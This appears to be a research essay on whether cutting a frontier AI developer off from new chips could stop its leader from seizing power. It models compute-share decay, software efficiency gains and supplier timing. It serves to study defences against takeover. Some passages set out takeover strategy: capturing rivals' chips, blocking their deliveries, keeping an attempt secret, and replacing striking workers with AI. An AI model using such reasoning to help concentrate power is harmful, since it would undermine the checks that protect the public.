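Here s₀ is its share on the day of the cut-off, *a* is the attrition rate, and *G* is the yearly growth factor of world capacity. The top of the fraction is the part of the fleet that survives a year, and the bottom is how much larger the world's stock has become.

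OpenAI's fleet makes a convenient example because it is the best documented. Suppose that every supplier had cut OpenAI off at the end of 2025, when it had 1.74 million H100e and the world had about 16 million running. Its share was then about 11%. With *G* = 3 and an attrition rate of 5%, which lies between the two rates calculated from Meta's clusters, the first year works out as follows:

- The fleet shrinks to 1.74 × 0.95 = 1.65 million H100e.
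- The world's capacity grows to 16 × 3 = 48 million H100e.
- The share falls to 1.65 ÷ 48 = 3.4%.

The share would be about 6% after six months and 1% after two years. It halves every seven months or so.

Almost all of this decline comes from other companies' growth. If no chips failed, the share after a year would be 3.6% instead of 3.4%. If chips failed at 5% a year but world capacity stayed the same, it would be 10.3%. Even at the worst failure rate on the Titan supercomputer, 23% a year, the share would be 2.8%. The fleet would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year for wear to reduce the share as much as a tripling of world capacity does. Better maintenance would therefore preserve the company's existing computing capacity but do very little to protect its share.

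The formula assumes that the world's capacity grows just as fast without the company's orders. This is reasonable during a shortage, since suppliers can sell the chips to someone else. If nobody else bought them and all other fleets tripled, OpenAI's share after a year would be 3.7%.

Chips that had already reached the company's data centers would make more difference. If OpenAI had been growing fourfold a year and had a full quarter of deliveries on site, its fleet would have reached about 2.5 million H100e before growth stopped. Its share would have risen slightly for three months, then fallen to about 4.9% by the end of the year.

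### When rivals overtake the frozen fleet

The world total includes many chips that no competitor of OpenAI uses. A company that cares about its rank needs to know when a particular rival will pass it. If the rival starts with R₀ and multiplies its fleet by *g* each year, it catches up with a frozen fleet of F₀ after

t = ln(F₀ ÷ R₀) ÷ ln[g ÷ (1 − a)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and *t* is in years. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 and leaves out wear, which would bring each date forward by less than a month.

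| Rival | Starting fleet (million H100e) | Months to pass OpenAI, growing 4-fold a year | Months, growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 8.9 | 13.5 |

OpenAI would go from probably the largest of the five fleets to the smallest in about nine months if all its rivals quadrupled their capacity, and in about 14 months at the slower rate. In the faster case, Anthropic would have nearly three times OpenAI's capacity by the end of the first year.

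These dates depend on uncertain starting estimates. DeepMind may already have been ahead. Anthropic's 90% range is 0.84 to 1.72 million H100e, so at 4-fold growth it might have passed OpenAI within a few days or taken more than six months. Epoch AI doesn't know enough about DeepMind or Meta's lab to measure how fast either is growing. SpaceXAI would probably have taken longer than nine months, because its parent company rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026. That deal would have helped Anthropic pass OpenAI sooner.

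### If world growth slows

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect construction to slow because revenue won't match the investment. They cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A stock market crash in early November then wiped out about $3 trillion. In August, Epoch AI had concluded from Anthropic's plans that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). The crash may have made that less certain.

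A frozen fleet would keep falling behind for some time even if spending slowed. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending stayed at its 2025 level and that trend continued, additions would still grow about 30% a year. In the example above, the stock would grow from 3 units to 5.6 in the first year and about 9 in the second.

The next table applies several growth rates to OpenAI's 11% share, with 5% attrition throughout.

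| World growth | Share after one year | Share after two years | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 3.1% | 0.9% | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 3.4% | 1.1% | 7 months |
| 2.6-fold | 4.0% | 1.5% | 8 months |
| 2.25-fold | 4.6% | 1.9% | 10 months |
| Spending flat at 2025 level | 5.5% | 3.3% | 12 months |

The 2.25-fold annual rate comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would reach 100 million H100e by December 2027, and the forecast has held up well so far. If the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 grew at that rate for two years, the total would be 101 million. The rate is also close to the growth of about 2.3-fold a year that Epoch AI found in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019.

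In all these cases, the fleet's share halves in seven months to a year. A collapse in spending could lengthen that time, but a frozen fleet could hold its position for several years only if the industry nearly stopped buying chips.

### If rivals lose their supply too

A war or earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories would affect every large developer outside China. Companies could still install the chips they had already received. If other companies received all of the roughly 4 million H100e that had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, OpenAI's share would fall from 11% to about 9%. After that, its share would stay roughly constant as long as every fleet wore out at the same rate. A cut-off that hit everyone would therefore leave the fleets in the same order by size.

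By the same arithmetic, a leader has a reason to block rivals' deliveries, and one with enough influence over the American government might try to stop new chips from reaching other American companies. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If all American fleets stopped growing while foreign ones continued to triple, world capacity would grow only about 1.6-fold in a year, and OpenAI's share would fall to 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

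That estimate favors the leader, because TSMC could redirect American companies' chip orders to buyers elsewhere, provided those buyers had the power and buildings to use them. Foreign companies would also start from a low base. China's whole stock of chips at the end of 2025 was probably about the size of OpenAI's fleet, and it is split among many owners. Huawei's Horinger data center, one of the country's largest, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

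### Larger shares and captured fleets

A larger starting share delays the decline without slowing it. With *G* = 3 and 5% attrition, a company that starts with 22% reaches 11% after about seven months and then follows the same path as a company that started there. The delay from any increase in the fleet is

time gained = ln(enlarged fleet ÷ original fleet) ÷ ln[G ÷ (1 − a)]

OpenAI probably has a larger share now than in the example. If its fleet quadrupled again in 2026 while the world's tripled, it would end the year with about 7 million H100e, or 14.5% of the total. That would delay the decline by only about three months.

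In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and grow a third faster than the total, their joint share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A company cut off at that point might own a large part of the world's capacity. If it held 40%, and suppliers sent all the chips it would have received to others so that world capacity still tripled in a year, its share would fall to about 13%. If others could only triple their own fleets, it would keep about 17%.

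A leader could also try to enlarge the fleet by taking over other companies' chips. If OpenAI's leader gained control of Colossus 1, the extra 300,000 H100e would delay the decline by less than two months. Taking all of Anthropic's capacity would delay it by about five months and would also remove a rival that was about to pass OpenAI.

In the extreme case, a leader who gained control of the big American hosts would hold a majority of the world's AI computing for less than a year if suppliers cut off new chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If everyone else's fleets tripled each year, the rest of the world would match the five in about nine months. It would need less than four months if it could also absorb every chip the five had expected to receive, but that is unlikely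 because it would have to find data centers for the extra chips.

### Why compute share is an imperfect measure of capability

Developers with similar amounts of computing can have very different models. At the end of 2025, Meta's lab had about 1 million H100e, not far below Anthropic's 1.19 million. Yet in May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to try to catch up in frontier AI, while Anthropic was one of the two leaders. Anthropic probably had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That record is weaker evidence than the gap between Meta and Anthropic, because Anthropic's fleet had grown a great deal by then.

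How a company uses its chips matters as much as how many it has. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. If it moved all of that to research, its research capacity would double overnight. A rival that quadrupled its computing every year and kept the same split between research and customers would need six months to match that gain. OpenAI could make this move only once, and it would lose the revenue from those customers.

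The location of the chips matters too, because large training runs are easier when many chips are at the same site. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while a frozen company's biggest site would stay the same size. Google's planned Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027, more than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

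Compute share can also understate how far a frozen fleet has fallen behind, because H100e undercounts new chips' capacity to run agents. The world's agent-running capacity grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. If OpenAI had started with 11% of that capacity, it would have had about 2.2% after a year of growth at that rate, rather than 4.0%.

The measure also exaggerates the decline in another way. More than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 was outside the five largest developers, and much of it ran recommendation systems, image generators and other models that don't compete with frontier developers' models. If that computing doubled, OpenAI's compute share would fall, but its position against Anthropic would not change. Better software can also get more out of any fleet, and neither the share nor the overtaking dates account for that.

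### What a fixed fleet can still do

A fleet's share falls as others add chips, but some tasks don't depend on how much compute others have. After a year without new chips, OpenAI's fleet in the example would still have 1.65 million H100e, more than four times what the company used at the end of 2024. Any model that ran on the fleet before the cut-off would still run, at almost the same speed and in almost as many copies.

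Suppose that a task needs 1 million H100e. The fleet could perform it until wear had reduced 1.74 million to 1 million:

t = ln(1.74 ÷ 1) ÷ −ln(1 − a)

This gives almost 11 years at an attrition rate of 5%, about six years at 9% and a little over two at 23%. The longer periods are doubtful because failures may well become more frequent as chips age. But even the shortest period is far longer than the few months rivals would need to overtake the fleet.

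Transcribing and searching all of a country's phone calls is a fixed task. The number of calls doesn't grow when other companies buy more chips, so a fleet that can handle them on the day of the cut-off can probably still handle them two years later. But if the defenders of a computer network use AI to find and repair weaknesses, breaking into it gets harder as their models improve, and an attacker with a frozen fleet may fail at something that would have worked six months earlier.

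Training is also partly a fixed task. A run that needs a certain number of operations takes about as long on the same chips after a cut-off as before it, and Epoch AI notes that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing. A company could train a larger model by running its chips for longer. But rivals that quadruple their capacity can finish the same run in a quarter of the time, or complete a run four times as large in the same time.

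## Whether better software can make up for missing chips

A company that can't get more chips can still find better ways to use the ones it has. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with less computing. It can come from new model designs, cleaner training data or better training procedures, none of which a chip supplier can withhold.

### Effective compute

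Effective compute combines the two sources of growth:

E = F × A

F is the fleet's hardware capacity in H100e, and A is the efficiency of the company's methods, set at 1 on the day of the cut-off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If A rises to 3, a model that needed 3 million chip-hours of training at the cut-off needs only 1 million.

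The table again uses OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, with 5% attrition, and compares it with Anthropic's fleet, growing fourfold a year. The assumption is that both use the same methods, which improve threefold a year. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| | Day of cut-off | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardware, no new chips | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| OpenAI's effective compute | 1.74 | 5.0 | 14 |
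| Anthropic's effective compute | 1.19 | 14 | 171 |

After two years, OpenAI would have fewer working chips but could do about eight times as much with each one, so its models could keep getting better. It would still lose its lead just as fast as if nobody's methods improved. After a year, Anthropic would have 2.9 times as much effective compute as OpenAI, the same ratio as for hardware alone, because the same A multiplies both companies' hardware.

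To keep its position against a particular rival, the cut-off company needs

own yearly efficiency gain = rival's yearly efficiency gain × *g* ÷ (1 − *a*)

where *g* is the yearly growth of the rival's fleet and *a* is the attrition rate. If the rival's methods improve threefold and its fleet grows fourfold, the cut-off company's methods have to improve 12.6-fold every year. If the rival's fleet grows only 2.5-fold, the figure is still 7.9-fold.

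The company also has to keep these better methods to itself. Suppose that rivals learn each method *L* years after the company starts using it, and that methods improve by a factor *p* each year. The company's advantage in efficiency then never exceeds *p*^*L*. Against a rival that starts with an equal fleet, it stays ahead for

t = *L* × ln *p* ÷ ln[*g* ÷ (1 − *a*)]

| How long methods stay secret | Time ahead if methods improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 10-fold a year |
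|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 6 months | 4.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 12 months | 9.2 months | 19 months |

These figures assume that the rival's fleet grows fourfold a year and that the rival learns everything from the cut-off company. A rival that made discoveries of its own would catch up sooner.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long their secrets last, but the companies clearly think some are worth keeping. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But researchers who change jobs take much of this knowledge with them, and a company might lose quite a few researchers if its leader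 were trying to seize power.

### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues used data on 230 models. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post that collects such figures, adds a guess of about 4-fold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another estimate of about 3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year.

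In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out where the gains in training efficiency came from. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

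This division of the gains is fairly good news for a company without new chips. Patel and Han argue that research on models has been valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, since big runs tend to fail in ways small ones don't. A company that can't add chips has less use for that research. It can still use better data if it has enough computing to test which data help. However, Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

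All of these estimates are far below 12.6-fold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of 10-fold yearly gains inside AI companies. If the rumors are true, the leading companies have better methods than the public record shows. But if rivals' software is also improving 10-fold a year, the cut-off company would need to improve its own about 42-fold a year to keep up with a rival whose chip fleet was quadrupling annually.

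### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining results

In November 2026, OpenAI published an unusually direct record of its progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

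log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)

Lower scores are better. A model that was always certain and right would score zero, and one that always gave the correct next piece of text a 50% chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

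*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, fitted a line with one bend to the results of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This can't be attributed to software progress alone, because OpenAI also had more and better chips in 2026 than before, and a lower loss can come from a larger training run as well as from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposes an ordinary explanation for the jump: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and ran larger training runs on computing power it could have used for them earlier. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only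 that other explanations should have to beat it.

If gw is right, the pace of 2026 partly reflects catching up and won't last. But the explanation also shows how a company cut off from new chips might still make a big advance. A developer whose largest training run uses a tenth of its fleet could use half instead, and train with five times as much computing in the same number of weeks. It would have less left for customers and experiments, and it could do this only once.

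The measure is also incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. The improvement came mostly from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He likewise notes that the curve leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that a change in how the models divide text into pieces may have distorted the comparison.

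Broader measures of ability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note from December 5, which suggests this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has checked less thoroughly than its usual reports. The difference would matter to a company that can't add chips, because producing extra text uses more of its limited computing capacity.

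METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic was also adding chips quickly. Both companies progressed faster while adding chips, so their records don't show what the same researchers could have done without the additional chips.

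### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to think that a company without new chips would improve more slowly. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer, the type of model behind most modern language AI, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap.

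They then compared transformers with LSTMs at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 350-fold at the amounts of computing developers used in 2023. A better way of dividing computing between model size and training data also helped more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

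Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 produced a total gain of about 3,360-fold at the largest scale, but perhaps only 20-fold for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations. They conclude that limits on computing, including the supply of chips, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. A chip shortage could also make good ideas harder to find, because some of the best look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run.

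OpenAI would keep the gains it already had, because its frozen fleet would still be very large. But it would miss the extra benefit that existing methods bring as training runs grow, which a growing rival would get. A new method might also help the rival more, even if both companies learned of it at the same time. In the effective compute table above, both companies gain equally from every new method, which slightly overstates how well OpenAI would do.

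The result is a long extrapolation from small models. The largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many billions. The study also covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Davidson accepts that some gains depend on scale but thinks the effect on a fixed fleet is small. He explains why with invented numbers. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026, it uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and finds that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well. It calculates a gain of

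10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3-fold

Part of this gain comes from the larger run. To exclude it, the company should test the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because the company's training runs only tripled between the two measurements. A comparison with a method from 2012 would need a far bigger correction.

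Davidson's argument depends on how companies measure their progress. He is guessing at this and asks them to publish the data that would settle it. Until they do, the figure of 2.5-fold rather than 3.3-fold illustrates the kind of difference to expect, but it isn't an estimate.

### AI that does AI research on fixed hardware

People have done most of the research behind these gains. If AI could do it instead, better software might lead to more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this could make progress faster and faster even if the amount of hardware stayed the same. This is the best case for a company cut off from new chips, because the chips it already has would run the AI researchers.

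The argument turns on a number called *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If *r* is 2, a doubling of research effort leads to two doublings of efficiency. On fixed hardware, higher efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers, so the next round of research starts with more effort than the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and progress slows. In Davidson's illustrative chart, software improves explosively within five to eight months of full automation if *r* is high enough.

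Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs that such a process had begun. They estimate that AI research would have to speed up by at least 15% each time models gained one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. Using companies' reports on how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual speedup has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

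The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers would quickly produce more ideas than the company could test. Some models of this process omit this constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, studies when AI can replace human researchers but explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training stops the acceleration.

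Economists describe the issue with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A bakery with ten ovens can't bake much more bread by hiring a hundred extra bakers, so its σ is close to zero. A farm might get the same harvest from fewer tractors and more workers, which would give it a higher σ. In AI research, the two inputs are computing for experiments, *K*, and researchers, *L*. With equal weight on both, the standard formula is

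research output = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what happens if a company gets 100 times as many researchers, in the form of AI, but no more computing.

| σ | Research output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it.

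Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, these companies bought much more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers can replace computing fairly easily, so rapid progress on a fixed fleet of chips looks possible.

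They got a very different answer when they measured experiments relative to the size of the best models. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so researchers might need experiments close to full size. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

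The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some wages are guesses from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The assumption also fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used most of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments, not final training runs.

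The second version is less discouraging for a cut-off company than it first appears, because the number of near-full-size experiments the company can run depends on the ratio of its research computing to the size of a full training run. With a frozen fleet, it can run as many of these experiments each year as before if it keeps its models the same size, but only a quarter as many if it tries to match a rival whose training runs have quadrupled in size.

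A high σ wouldn't by itself give the cut-off company an advantage either. A rival with three times the chips could run three times as many AI researchers and experiments. To gain one, the company would need to start the process well before anyone else or have much better AI researchers than its rivals. Its lead would also have to grow faster than theirs while its methods stayed secret.

### Chinese developers under export controls

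The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, so the work of Chinese developers is some evidence of what software can do when chips are scarce. Nvidia responded to the restrictions with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023.

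DeepSeek had bought H800s in the meantime, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how it trained a leading model on 2,048 of them in about two months. Meta had used eight times as many chips for Llama 3 405B earlier that year. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, which avoided much of the delay caused by the slow connections. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text.

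Efficiency work of this kind helped DeepSeek get more from its chips, but the company didn't think such work removed the need for them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was the company's main problem.

By late 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models was small on public benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead is probably larger than these estimates.

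Three months is very little for a country whose entire stock of chips was about the size of OpenAI's fleet a year earlier. But Chinese developers have had several kinds of help that a company completely cut off from new chips might not get.

Overseas rental may be the most important. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that rented chips explain much of Moonshot's recent pace. If each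 release brought the same improvement as before and the leaders kept their current pace, Moonshot would fall about six months further behind every year.

Smuggling adds more chips, but nobody can measure well how many. At $40,000 per installed H100, the $2.5 billion worth of hardware in the Supermicro case would be about 60,000 chips, or 30 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

Domestic chips from Huawei have let Chinese chip fleets keep growing, and even slow growth leaves them in a much better position than none. Huawei's sites are still small by American standards, though, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger shows.

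**Learning from others' models** through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, provides some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. American companies have been trying to stop this. A company that is cut off from chips while it leads the field has no stronger model to copy. Once rivals passed it, distillation could help it stay within a few months of them, but only if it had access to their models.

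These sources of help make the Chinese record look better than software alone would have made it. Two other differences would favor a leading American company facing a cut-off. Chinese developers started from behind, and most never had anything close to 1.7 million H100e. The American company would start with far more computing and with the staff and methods that had put it at the frontier.

### Russian developers after 2022

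Russia is closer to a case where official supply stopped. Nvidia suspended sales there in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and closed its Russian business later that year. In June 2022, the Russian technology company Yandex released YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters. Yandex said training took 65 days on 800 A100s. Those chips equal only about 250 H100e, but the suspension of sales didn't stop Yandex from using them.

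Some Russian developers later built on foreign models, which takes far less computing than training a comparable model from scratch. T-Bank, a large online bank, based its 2024 T-pro model on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so T-Bank could benefit from Alibaba's chips without having access to them.

Russia's experience is weak evidence about what would happen if a frontier developer were cut off from new chips. Russian companies had few chips before 2022, many of their engineers left the country after the invasion, and sanctioned chips kept reaching Russia through other countries. A leading American developer would have thousands of times as many chips as Yandex used for YaLM. It would probably gain less from downloaded models, because the best of them were still about three months behind the frontier in December 2026.

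## What the delay means for a leader who seizes control

Without new chips, a company takes several months to lose its lead. Losing it could defeat a leader who needs the lead for years, but not one who needs it for only a few weeks.

### A timing test

A cut-off can stop an attempt only if

D + L < S

- **D** is the time from the start of the attempt until suppliers stop deliveries. It includes noticing the attempt, agreeing on what it is and acting.
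- **L** is the time from then until the fleet loses the advantage that the attempt depends on.
- **S** is the time from the start until the leader has secured control, meaning that opponents inside the country can no longer reverse it.

If the leader secures control first, suppliers can still punish the leader by withholding chips, but only until the leader restores supply by law, force or bargaining.

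When an attempt needs AI of a fixed ability, L is several years, because an installed fleet wears out slowly. A cut-off then fails the test for almost any S. It has a chance only when the leader needs a lead over someone, such as a rival company or a government that uses the rival's AI to defend itself. In that case,

L = ln(k ÷ m) ÷ ln[g ÷ (1 − a)]

Here *k* is the company's effective compute divided by its strongest opponent's on the day of the cut-off, and *m* is the smallest ratio that would still be enough. As before, *g* is the yearly growth of the opponent's fleet and *a* is the attrition rate, for which we use 5% below. The formula assumes that both sides' methods improve equally fast.

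| Lead at the cut-off | Lead still needed | L if the opponent's fleet grows 4-fold a year | L if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Equality | 3.4 months | 5.0 months |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | Equality | 5.8 months | 8.6 months |
| 10 times | Equality | 19 months | 29 months |

Chips alone are unlikely to give any company a tenfold lead. Forethought expects that if one project's AI took over AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability.

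### Three cases

Suppose a company trying to seize control has twice the effective compute of its strongest opponent, the opponent's fleet grows fourfold a year, and the attempt fails once the opponent catches up.

| Case | S | L | Latest time for a cut-off to stop the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned fleet, fast attempt | 6 weeks | 5.8 months | None, since even the first day is too late |
| Gradual accumulation of power | 24 months | 5.8 months | About month 18 |
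| Rented fleet, every host refuses | Any | Almost zero | Just before the leader secures control |

The six weeks are an assumption, since nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup. Conventional coups usually succeed or fail within days. If every supplier refused on the first day, the company's lead would shrink from 2 times to about 1.7 times after six weeks. This would stop the attempt only if the company's starting lead was less than 18% above what it needed. If suppliers took two weeks to act, that margin would have to be under 12%.

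In the gradual case, a cut-off could be very effective. After two years without new chips, the company would have about a ninth of its opponent's capacity. Even if suppliers took a year to act, the company would lose its lead around month 18, six months before the leader could secure control. But if the company had a tenfold lead, suppliers would have to act within the first five months.

But a gradual attempt has no obvious start. Forethought describes how AI could assist democratic backsliding, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power. Many of the steps might look lawful, and the company would keep paying its bills. Meanwhile, the leader would be gaining influence over the government. If the leader could use it to compel suppliers by month 12, the suppliers would have to act well before then, when the evidence was weaker.

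A slow attempt is also easy to pause. If suppliers stopped deliveries in month 6, the leader could deny everything and wait for them to resume. If they resumed after three months, the company would have lost three months of growth, and the leader would still be in place.

Rented chips are different because hosts can switch them off. A refusal by hosts that run a share *h* of the fleet reduces the company's lead at once, by as much as a chip suppliers' cut-off would over

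−ln(1 − h) ÷ ln[g ÷ (1 − a)]

With the same growth and attrition, losing a quarter of the fleet is equivalent to going 2.4 months without new chips, and losing half is equivalent to 5.8 months. Two hosts with a quarter of the fleet each could therefore erase a twofold lead in a day. The remaining delay is D, the time it takes to convince them. Six weeks may be enough to do so if the attempt to seize control is public, but not if the leader can keep it secret until near the end.

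### Why a slow cut-off might still deter

A leader can't know S in advance. A leader who planned for six weeks but still faced serious resistance a year later would have less than half of the opponent's computing capacity, because the opponent would have kept buying chips. Governments that opposed the leader could buy them too. The threat of a cut-off therefore adds risk to any attempt that might drag on, even if it does little against one that goes to plan.

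Holding a country also takes longer than seizing it, and may take more computing. Forethought points out that a new ruler could defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing workers with AI. A common estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly half of an H100's peak. If each AI worker needed that much computing, the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 3.4 million of them. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 17 million people.

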